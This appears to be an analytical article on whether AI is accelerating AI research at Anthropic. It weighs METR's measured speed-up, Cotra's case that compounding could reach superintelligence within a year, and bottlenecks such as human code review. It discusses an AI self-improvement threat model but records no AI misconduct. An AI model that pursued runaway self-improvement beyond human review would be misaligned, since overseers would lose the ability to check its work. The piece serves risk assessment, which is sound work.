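The 9% is also an average over a period in which the models changed a great deal. Suppose that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would be the same, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by about 17%, which is above the threshold. The average therefore can't rule out that the loop has recently become strong enough. In a note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and also say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

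### Measurements at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automation must be a plausible cause. In August 2026, the company said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

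In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work, but that there had been no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. These statements are compatible, because even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI also helps with work that people lead, so the share that Claude leads is a poor measure of the overall pace.

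METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November with a more direct measurement. METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Their main evidence was that scores on the company's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

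The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction.

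METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. On that guess, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The overall pace of progress can therefore have doubled without AI alone doubling it, and much of the disagreement with Anthropic's September statement is about how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

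Outsiders cannot check that division, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and he promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

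METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report and judged it plausible that the company's models from mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the line through Anthropic's scores suddenly became about twice as steep around October 2025. If progress were compounding, with each speed-up producing a larger one, the line would keep getting steeper. A single change in slope could equally come from one improvement in how the company uses AI, after which progress continues at the new, faster rate.

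### Will the speed-up feed itself?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks it could do so very quickly. She argues that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so if AI doubled the pace of overall progress without faster growth in compute, it must have more than doubled the rate at which algorithms improve. She allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

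Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten, because ideas have also become harder to find since the acceleration began. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier was half that. Cotra argues that if further improvements in AI keep adding to researchers' speed, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

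The match between 10 and 12 is weak support. If labour accounted for a third of research instead of half, her method would require 8 to 27 times as much labour, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. That range is wide enough to fit many survey results. The staff estimates came from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

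Self-reported productivity can't show that the loop has become self-sustaining either. Under Cotra's assumption about labour and compute, doubling productivity raises research effort by 41%. By Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, that increase would make the loop self-sustaining only if the best internal model scored less than about 2.3 ECI points above Mythos 5.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also expects compounding soon and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This is some evidence for his view, since METR had unusually good access, but a bottleneck may not be visible until research is fast enough to reach it.

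Human checking could be one bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it. Speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

It is hard to tell from the volume of code whether such a limit applies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, speaking for himself and not for METR, points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only up to a limit. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, output could at most double. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that the bottleneck is not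 strict, unless much of the extra code adds little.

Cunningham and colleagues list several other reasons why an acceleration might fade. Experiments and training runs need compute, and some algorithms may help only in larger training runs. Shortages of good data, money or electricity could also limit progress, as could public opposition to data centres. AI may also become very good at tasks that are easy to check without improving as much at others. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, so it would not show that difference.

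They also expect *growth spurts*, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. For example, if software already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. The same limit applies if two necessary processes each use half of the training compute and AI can improve only one. Making that process a thousand times more efficient would not quite double overall efficiency, and the next speed-up would have to come from the other process.
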